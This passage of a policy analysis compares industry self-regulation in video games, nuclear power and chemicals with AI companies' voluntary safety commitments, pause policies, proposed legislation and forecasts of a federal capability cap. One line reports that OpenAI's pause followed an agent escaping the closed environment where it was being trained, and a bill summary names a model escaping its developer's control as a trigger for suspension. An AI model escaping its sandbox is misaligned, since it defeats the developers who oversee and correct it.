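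The companies had been unable to agree until then. Sega had its own rating system, which its rival Nintendo refused to use. Nintendo had replaced the blood in its version of *Mortal Kombat* with sweat, and Sega's bloodier version outsold it. No company wanted to be the only one to hold back, and the threat of a law solved this because the law would apply to all of them if they failed to agree. They formed a trade association in the spring of 1994, its Entertainment Software Rating Board began rating games that September, and Lieberman's bill went no further.

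The board has stronger means of enforcement than Responsible Care had at first. It can fine publishers for hiding content from its raters, and the big console makers and retailers generally refuse unrated games, so a publisher that stays out loses most of its market. Shops were slower to enforce the ratings. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission sent teenagers to buy games rated for people 17 and over, and 85% succeeded. By 2011 the figure was 13%. Between those dates the commission repeated the test and published the results, and legislators kept proposing laws.

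Ratings did not end the demand for laws. California banned the sale of violent games to minors in 2005, and several other states passed similar bans. Courts blocked them, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's law as a violation of free speech. The majority's opinion cited the industry's ratings as one reason the state didn't need the law, so self-regulation helped to defeat the law after it had passed. The ruling also suggests that Lieberman's threat was weaker than the industry believed in 1994, because courts might have struck down a federal rating requirement too.

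### Nuclear operators and their regulator

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American reactor operators knew that a second accident at any company's plant could end the whole industry. In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and all of them joined. Its teams, which include engineers from rival companies, visit each plant about every two years and give it a score. The institute keeps the scores confidential but reads them out to the chief executives at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

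The institute works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency with far stronger powers, including licensing reactors and shutting them down. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because an operator that ignored its peers would have to deal with the commission.

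Automatic emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a plant, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The institute wasn't the only cause, since the commission also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island. The industry also suited self-regulation because it had only a few dozen operators, and most had local monopolies, so a company that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less. Chemical makers, like game publishers in 1993, had no such protection from competitors.

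The institute delayed one rule for about a decade. In 1982 Congress told the commission to set requirements for training plant staff. The commission instead endorsed the institute's system for accrediting training programmes and wrote no binding rule. A campaign group sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that the commission's policy of relying on the industry did not satisfy Congress's instruction to issue regulations. The commission issued a rule in 1993, modelled on what the industry was already doing and broad enough for the institute's system to satisfy.

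### What the models, tests and histories agree on

Companies do more when a law looks likely. Models of self-regulation are built on this assumption, and the emissions data are consistent with it. The histories fit too, since game publishers who could not agree for a year did so within months of Lieberman's bill. An industry that has calmed its critics therefore has less reason to keep its promises, unless something else holds it to them. The NRC held nuclear operators to theirs, while retailers, undercover government tests and a steady supply of bills held game publishers to theirs.

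Full participation matters in all three kinds of evidence. In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies fail to reach a deal when too many leave the work to others. Malhotra and colleagues found that demand for regulation fell most when a whole industry joined. The games ratings and the nuclear institute covered nearly every important company in their industries. Responsible Care covered 130 of about 1,500 chemical companies in its first full year, though those companies owned about a third of the plants.

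The evidence is weakest on whether voluntary programmes deliver what the public thinks they do. The simplest model assumes that people can see exactly what a programme is worth. Chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme kept their promises on accidents, but did no better on emissions than companies that had promised nothing. If modest programmes reduce public support for a law, as Malhotra and colleagues found, a programme like Responsible Care could prevent a law while doing little to reduce pollution. Outside inspection is the obvious safeguard, but the chemical industry did not adopt it until sixteen years after the programme began.

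Self-regulation has seldom replaced law. Nuclear reactors had a government regulator before the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the gene researchers' rules became government guidelines within about sixteen months of the Asilomar conference. The video game industry came closest to replacing law with its own rules, partly because the First Amendment limits how governments can regulate games.

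### Whether a failed bill is evidence

The failure of the 1977 bills and Lieberman's bill is weak evidence that self-regulation forestalls law, because Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills its members introduce. Even a bill with a powerful sponsor and several hearings probably fails more often than it passes.

The failure of a single bill to limit AI models is weak evidence that self-regulation forestalls law. As a rough illustration, suppose such a bill normally has a 20% chance of becoming law, and that self-regulation, if it works, halves this to 10%. The bill then fails 90% of the time if self-regulation works and 80% of the time if it does nothing. Someone who began with even odds that self-regulation works should raise that probability to only about 53% after one bill fails, and to about 59% after three fail. A bill that passed would be stronger evidence, because that is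 half as likely if self-regulation works, and it should lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

The best evidence of whether self-regulation forestalled a law is the reason the bill failed, and the games case is the strongest by that test. The bill set a condition for the industry, the industry met it in time, and the sponsors stopped pushing. In the genetics case, the sponsor instead cited new evidence about the risk, and scientists were also lobbying heavily. I would give self-regulation some credit there, mainly for supplying the guidelines that made it easy to do nothing more.

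These histories are also a biased sample, like the collections of halted technologies. People remember Asilomar because no law followed, while few histories of the Clean Air Act spend long on what chemical companies had promised the year before. Even a complete list of industries threatened with regulation would be hard to interpret, because the most threatened industries are the most likely to restrain themselves. A simple comparison might then find that self-regulating industries get more laws than others, even if each would have got a stricter law without self-regulation.

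## AI companies' voluntary commitments and proposals

AI companies supply most of the evidence about their own restraint, and no public records exist for them like the emissions records King and Lenox used to check the chemical industry's promises. Their record of restraint begins in 2019, when one company held back a model. By November 2026, the heads of two rival companies were asking for limits on the whole industry.

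### GPT-2 and the first size limit

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model.

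| Month in 2019 | Largest version available |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters in the two smallest versions of GPT-2, reporting 117 million and 345 million. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

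Parameter count was a reasonable basis for limiting the release of GPT-2 because its four versions shared one design and one set of training data, so the larger ones were reliably better. OpenAI lost little by withholding the larger versions, since GPT-2 wasn't a product. The limit was effective only until someone else could spend $50,000 to train a comparable model. OpenAI never published the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and instead sold access to it, which earned money and let the company watch for misuse.

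### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the Biden White House. They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, with outside help, and to share what they learned about risks. They would guard unreleased weights against theft, encourage people to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also promised to study harms such as bias and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already released. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024.

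Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers used only public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose it gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. The scores therefore measure openness better than conduct. Still, rivals and legislators have little reason to rely on promises that outsiders can't check.

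These promises were to last until rules on the same subjects took effect. Regulation followed three months after the companies made them, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which included reporting requirements.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, went further. Each agreed to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would tell whether a model was approaching it. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. This is a capability cap, but each company sets its own and decides whether a model has reached it. The companies were due to publish their policies by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft.

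### Pledges to pause

Some companies had already written policies of this kind. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and said it would have to pause training of more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. The table compares the early wording of three policies with a later version of each.

| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind the models | February 2026: delay if Anthropic leads the race and its leaders see a significant risk of catastrophe |
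| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing any model whose risk remains "critical" despite safeguards | April 2025: still halts at "critical", but may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: hold back a model, or add precautions, if it nears a danger level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

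Each company's restraint now depends partly on its competitors. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral promises made little sense for Anthropic while its competitors were racing ahead. This is the free-riding problem from Segerson and Miceli's model. A company that stops alone takes all the losses, and the danger remains if its rivals carry on. But a clause about rivals is equally useful to a company that never meant to stop, because in a crowded industry it can nearly always point to a rival that has carried on.

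Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, defended such policies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* as early versions of a product, vague at first and improved with use. He suggested that critics look less at the rigour of the policies than at how often companies revise them and whether they settle the open questions. The companies revise their policies often, and Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which its first policy did not require. However, the changes to the rules on when to stop have mostly added exceptions.

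SB 53 has since given these documents some legal force in California, where a large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that this amounts to one submission for the law and another "for real". Companies have a reason to keep a separate legal version, since a state can fine them for breaking it. The differences between the two documents roughly show how much of its own policy a company is willing to have enforced.

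In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading laboratories would all have to join and show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one rival could always refuse.

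### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the 2023 promises but did not sign the accord.

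Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
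3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on a model's size or ability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so the six companies could hire six auditors who test different things. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

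The agreement states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies say they will carry out the steps whether or not that happens. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes opposite readings by people close to the agreement. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, spoke as if the work were complete, announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president.

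Sacks's interpretation is closer to how the economic models describe forestalling regulation. Most of the leading American developers joined the accord, and Malhotra and colleagues found that broad participation does the most to reduce demand for regulation. But no agency backs the accord the way one backed the nuclear operators' institute.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its models and training. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with China while keeping export controls on chips. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second would be "legally challenging" without government support.

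Antitrust law is a legal obstacle to a voluntary slowdown because it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back what they sell. Lawyers soon began advising companies on the problem, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* by Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026). A law or an official exemption would remove this obstacle, so even a company that wanted only a voluntary slowdown has a reason to ask the federal government for one.

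The 30 November essay proposed five elements for legislation, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally, not just before selling it. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do inside banks. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or release of any model that crossed one without matching safeguards.

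Amodei earlier considered limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. This is a conditional capability cap, and Parekh calls the combination close to "a license to train". Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Under his plan, however, a developer without adequate safeguards would have to stop until it had them.

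#### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. While a new model waits, researchers can still use the previous one. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one, a wait of $w$ days costs

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right) \text{ days of progress.}$$

Suppose the new model speeds up research by a quarter, so that $s = 1.25$. A 90-day wait then sets research back 18 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted sets it back about three. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the setbacks are 45 days and seven. The setback therefore grows as models become more useful to researchers, but the wait never stops research.

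Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next major model, Fable 5.2, 48 days later. At that rate, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of capability research until after its successor was on sale, if each counted as significantly more capable than the last.

Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI finds these waits too short and says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Common Dreams also reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so an agency that judges models one by one would end up officially approving dangerous work. Their objection applies to every proposal that depends on testing, including OpenAI's.

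#### The trouble with evaluators

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He argues that bank supervisors have power because they are sent by the government and backed by heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic, he says, would work among people who earn far more for similar work, and would eventually apply to join them. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

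Anthropic's early experience supports part of this. Anthropic gave METR inside access, and METR published a finding that made the company's technology look more alarming. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-level access because they want to protect their trade secrets. The November essay partly answers Karpf, because the evaluators could now come from the government or need a government licence.

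### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Altman and Brockman published their essay on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They also proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity and other tests.

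Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI's leaders say they want common standards because they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to anything comparable. An agreement with no inspector would not remove that uncertainty.

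In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes one of its ideas as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

### What restraint has cost

The companies say that they have already paid for being careful.

- OpenAI's leaders say that their September pause was costly. Constantin reports that it followed an agent's escape from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it.
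- Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu adds that the company was meanwhile seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors.
- Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general use for about four months in 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a lead of several months.
- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
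- Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Parekh.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks would be an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. Google kept releasing models, with four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

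Tech Trenches argues against taking the delay at face value, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month. The essay later presented the same decision as leadership. Still, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, and the prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus.

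Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. However, an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at the close, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay. Anthropic also benefited from the six-week delay by finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

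OpenAI's pause is harder to judge because the company has not said how long it lasted, how many models it covered or which release it delayed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Between Amodei's two essays, Anthropic privately showed members of Congress a bill that would have done much less than either essay proposed. Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would have required frontier developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and submit to independent evaluators, who would have had to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Its rules for stopping a model were far narrower.

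Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would have let only the Commerce Department suspend a model, and only after convincing a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

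Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and let officials write and update standards. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, the developer could pay them, and the Commerce Department could never define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also require a judge to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving it on sale.

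The bill would probably have prevented the government's action against Fable 5 in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline with a single order, because the researcher's demonstration that prompted the order would hardly have convinced a judge that 50 lives were at stake. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI cited this history in partial defence of the bill. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that a company that distrusts the present administration might sensibly want to limit the powers a president could most easily abuse. He thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall but handled auditors' access better.

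Anthropic replied that its bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. It conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would revise that wording. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

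| Document | Who could stop a model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company itself | None stated |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger of mass casualties or 1 billion dollars in damage |
| Amodei's second essay | A government agency | Unacceptable risk, or too much ability for the safeguards |
| Altman and Brockman's essay | Nobody named | Passing a shared threshold without adequate safeguards |

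### The campaign against state laws

The draft bill is part of a longer effort to replace state AI laws with one federal rule. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to override them.

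Companies have a valid complaint about conflicting state rules. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York will give it 72 hours, so every large developer will work to New York's deadline. lockestep1776 uses this example in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* to argue that one legislature should regulate a product that a company builds once and sells everywhere. Chilson (2026) adds in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* that the White House framework would leave ordinary state laws in force and wouldn't make companies immune from lawsuits.

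The number of conflicting rules is smaller than the campaign suggests. Sacks has cited 1,200 state bills, but Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* reports that of 1,136 proposed in 2025, 136 became law, and only 26 of those regulated private companies' use or development of AI. Opponents also object to what would replace state law. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) points out that the framework asks Congress not to create a new regulator, and compares the campaign to earlier ones by the tobacco and gun industries.

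Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, found that Congress rarely overrides state law without a federal rule to replace it, which suggests that AI companies would have to accept federal regulation in return. A deal is most likely when companies fear many state rules more than one national rule, and before the state rules have become entrenched. Anthropic's draft fits these conditions. Critics found it dangerous because, if Congress had passed it, states could not have capped frontier models for safety reasons, and any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress.

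### Motives

Critics and companies explain this record as an attempt to prevent a harsher law, a way to gain an advantage over smaller rivals, or a sincere concern that only common rules can address.

If companies make commitments to forestall laws, they should offer more as a law becomes more likely, and they have. The accord followed the Sanders bill by less than a week, and Amodei's second essay came four weeks after Democrats won Congress. But the timing proves little, because the same frightening incidents that made a law more likely would also worry a sincere executive. The draft bill is better evidence of forestalling. Hashim argued that it could prevent stronger regulation just as such regulation had become politically possible.

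Amodei's second essay fits this explanation less well, because a company trying to avoid regulation wouldn't normally ask for an agency that could stop its training runs. It might do so to avoid something worse, such as the permanent ban with prison terms that Casar and Sanders want. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote in response to the essay.

Critics in business emphasize AI companies' desire to gain an advantage over rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, says the rules would let established companies with many lawyers write the terms and then shut out newcomers. If complying cost 50 million dollars a year, it would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with 50 billion dollars in annual revenue, but half the revenue of a company with 100 million. Karpf calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", since the company already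 does most of what it wants the law to require.

Some details of the proposals don't support the charge. Amodei answers that the rules he has backed apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a critic's reply that model legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists defined a frontier model as one trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, when the leading models use about $10^{27}$. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the higher threshold in California's law, so the lower one would cover Anthropic as well as its smaller rivals.

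The waiting period, by contrast, would do the most harm to the company with the best model for doing research. Anthropic's critics disagree about whether it has that model. Karpf says the company is winning the race, while a commenter quoted by Hot Air accuses it of wanting the others to wait while it catches up. Chinese developers would most clearly benefit from a rule that binds only American ones, which is one reason Amodei pairs his plan with export controls.

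Sincere concern would explain why the companies' safety policies became conditional on their rivals' behavior, and why OpenAI complains that it can't see what others are doing. It would also explain why Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and opposed the 2025 attempt to block state laws, both of which exposed it to more regulation. Amodei has described another motive for acting first. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, but the practice could still spread to rivals even if they do.

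Karpf believes that concern and self-interest coexist at Amodei's company. He accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares. This mix of motives would also explain how the company could publish Amodei's essays and circulate its draft bill in the same autumn. Amodei, who writes about danger, and a lobbying team that remembers June 2026 may want different laws.

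Bullock has proposed the most useful test, which is for somebody to write the strong federal bill that Amodei's second essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. He predicts that it won't. A company's response to such a bill would depend on its motive. A company that wanted to forestall regulation would praise the bill in general but ask for changes whenever it came close to passing. One that wanted an advantage over competitors would defend the costly paperwork and, if it had the best model, oppose the waiting period. A sincerely worried company would accept the provisions that hurt it most, including a power to block its own training runs.

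A company may risk little by supporting a federal bill while President Trump can veto it. Its position on a state bill that the governor is likely to sign would be better evidence of its views. Federal lobbying reports are of limited help because they list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took.

A smaller test comes in January, when Anthropic's delay is due to end. The company has said it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. METR evaluators, who already work with Anthropic, could publish when pretraining starts, the conditions Anthropic set for starting, and whether it met them. OpenAI could publish the dates of its September pause and the names of the models involved, or it could set a number for its first limit early enough to stop something it still wants to build.

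## Forecasts and the steps to an enacted cap

A new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, and any bill the old one has not passed lapses. Sanders plans to reintroduce his superintelligence ban that month, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Forecasters have estimated the odds of AI laws since 2023, but hardly any of their questions concern a cap alone.

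### What the prediction markets cover

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 9 cents corresponds to odds of roughly 9%. The American exchange Kalshi runs a market on AI legislation. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, the contract pays out if a bill becomes federal law by a set date and does any of these things to products that use large language models:

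- forbids their creation
- limits how developers train them, for example by restricting training data or capping the number of parameters
- prevents their use for certain purposes, such as dealing with customers or acting on the web
- stops Americans from using foreign products of this kind, or stops American companies from selling theirs abroad

Kalshi's current version runs until 1 January 2027. A parameter cap is only an example within one of its four conditions. The law Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in October 2025 to keep companion chatbots away from children would probably trigger a payout if enacted, without making any model smaller. The terms exclude laws that mention AI only in passing. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025) still showed that year's contract at 1 cent after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes people who publish intimate images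 without consent, including AI-generated ones.

Polymarket, a rival exchange, uses even broader terms, which Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces. A law setting a maximum number of parameters would qualify, but so would one requiring human oversight of AI systems. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, and a single clause in it about human control of an AI system might be enough for the market to resolve to yes. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* listed the price at 9% in early June 2026. If one in twenty qualifying laws contained a parameter cap, that price would imply a chance below half a percent of a cap by the end of the year.

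Polymarket also has a market that pays out if a moratorium on new AI data centres becomes law "anywhere in the United States", according to Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*. One state's moratorium could settle it while developers kept training models in the other 49.

The forecasting question closest to a cap on models is on Manifold, where people trade with play money. In October 2025, traders in *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave a 13% chance that Congress would pass "Restrictions on AI models above a certain size or amount of compute" by 3 January 2027. Only 21 people had traded on the whole set of questions, and the wording could also cover a threshold that only triggers other requirements, like the one in California's SB 53. A broader Manifold market, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, stood at 26%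 in May 2026. One new safety requirement on any private developer during the year would be enough for it to resolve yes. Executive Order 14409 came out a few weeks later, but its review is voluntary.

In 2023 Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast without trading, asked whether the United States would, before 2026, limit the total computing capacity that a person or company may have. *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023) shows 38 forecasters at 1%, who correctly expected no such limit. A similar question that runs to 2050 stood at about 40% in June 2026. The background text, which Manifold's question of the same title copied, mentions cryptocurrency and the environment as possible reasons for a limit, so the 40% is not purely a forecast about AI. Metaculus' *Will any regulatory body ban the deployment of AI agents* (2025) gave a 28% chance of such a ban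 in an OECD country before 2030, but only ten people had answered, and the range shown beside the median was 5% to 80%.

Forecasters have also earned less trust on political questions like this one than on technical ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions from 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including that the largest training run in 2024 would use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but its political ones mostly didn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, which should make better odds easier to get. But he lists conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another, among the remaining challenges, and the odds of a cap after a disaster are a question of this kind.

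### Odds that a government blocks one model

The best recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, concerns a block on a single AI system. The institute questioned AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would hold back or limit an AI system's first public release for safety reasons. The experts' median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

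The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the survey closed, but the order does not count because Anthropic had already released both models. GPT-5.6 is a harder case. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to reporting quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. OpenAI went along with a request, so whoever judges the question has to decide whether a request that a company can't comfortably refuse is a restriction.

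Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to the Commission's powers under Article 93 of the AI Act. Those who expected a late one made the forestalling argument that voluntary restraint by the industry would replace government action.

A block on release is a weak limit. Andrew Curran, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that the GPT-5.6 arrangement slowed only the release of models, so the gap between laboratories' internal models and those available to the public would widen. A capability cap that covered training would also prevent laboratories from building models above the cap for internal use.

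### From committee to the President

Congress is the main route to a cap on training in the United States. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Two of the 56 senators are independents who vote with the party (Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*, 2026), and one of them is Sanders.

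A bill goes first to a committee, and most bills get no further. Only about 1% to 3% of the bills introduced in recent two-year Congresses became law under their own number. The share is several times higher when it includes bills whose text passed inside another bill, and a cap would be more likely to pass as part of a must-pass defence bill than as a separate act. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and choose what comes to the floor. Their plans include health subsidies and tariffs, according to the Rio Times, and the incoming chairman of the House Oversight Committee is already preparing investigations of the administration. AI will compete with these for attention, though the law firm WilmerHale expects it to top the new Congress's agenda.

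Democrats also disagree among themselves about a superintelligence ban. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives see the ban as a top priority for Congress and for potential presidential candidates, but that in August leading candidates were avoiding even the question of a pause. In June, before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan published a milder proposal, a 269-page discussion draft that would have required audits of frontier developers and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and that Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

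Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Budget bills are exempt from this rule, but senators can strike provisions that have little to do with the budget, probably including a ban on training. A tax on large training runs might survive.

President Trump would then have to sign the bill. According to The Rio Times, he threatened before the election to "veto everything" that a Democratic Congress sent him, but suggested on 20 November that he might cooperate on healthcare. His remarks about AI that autumn were inconsistent.

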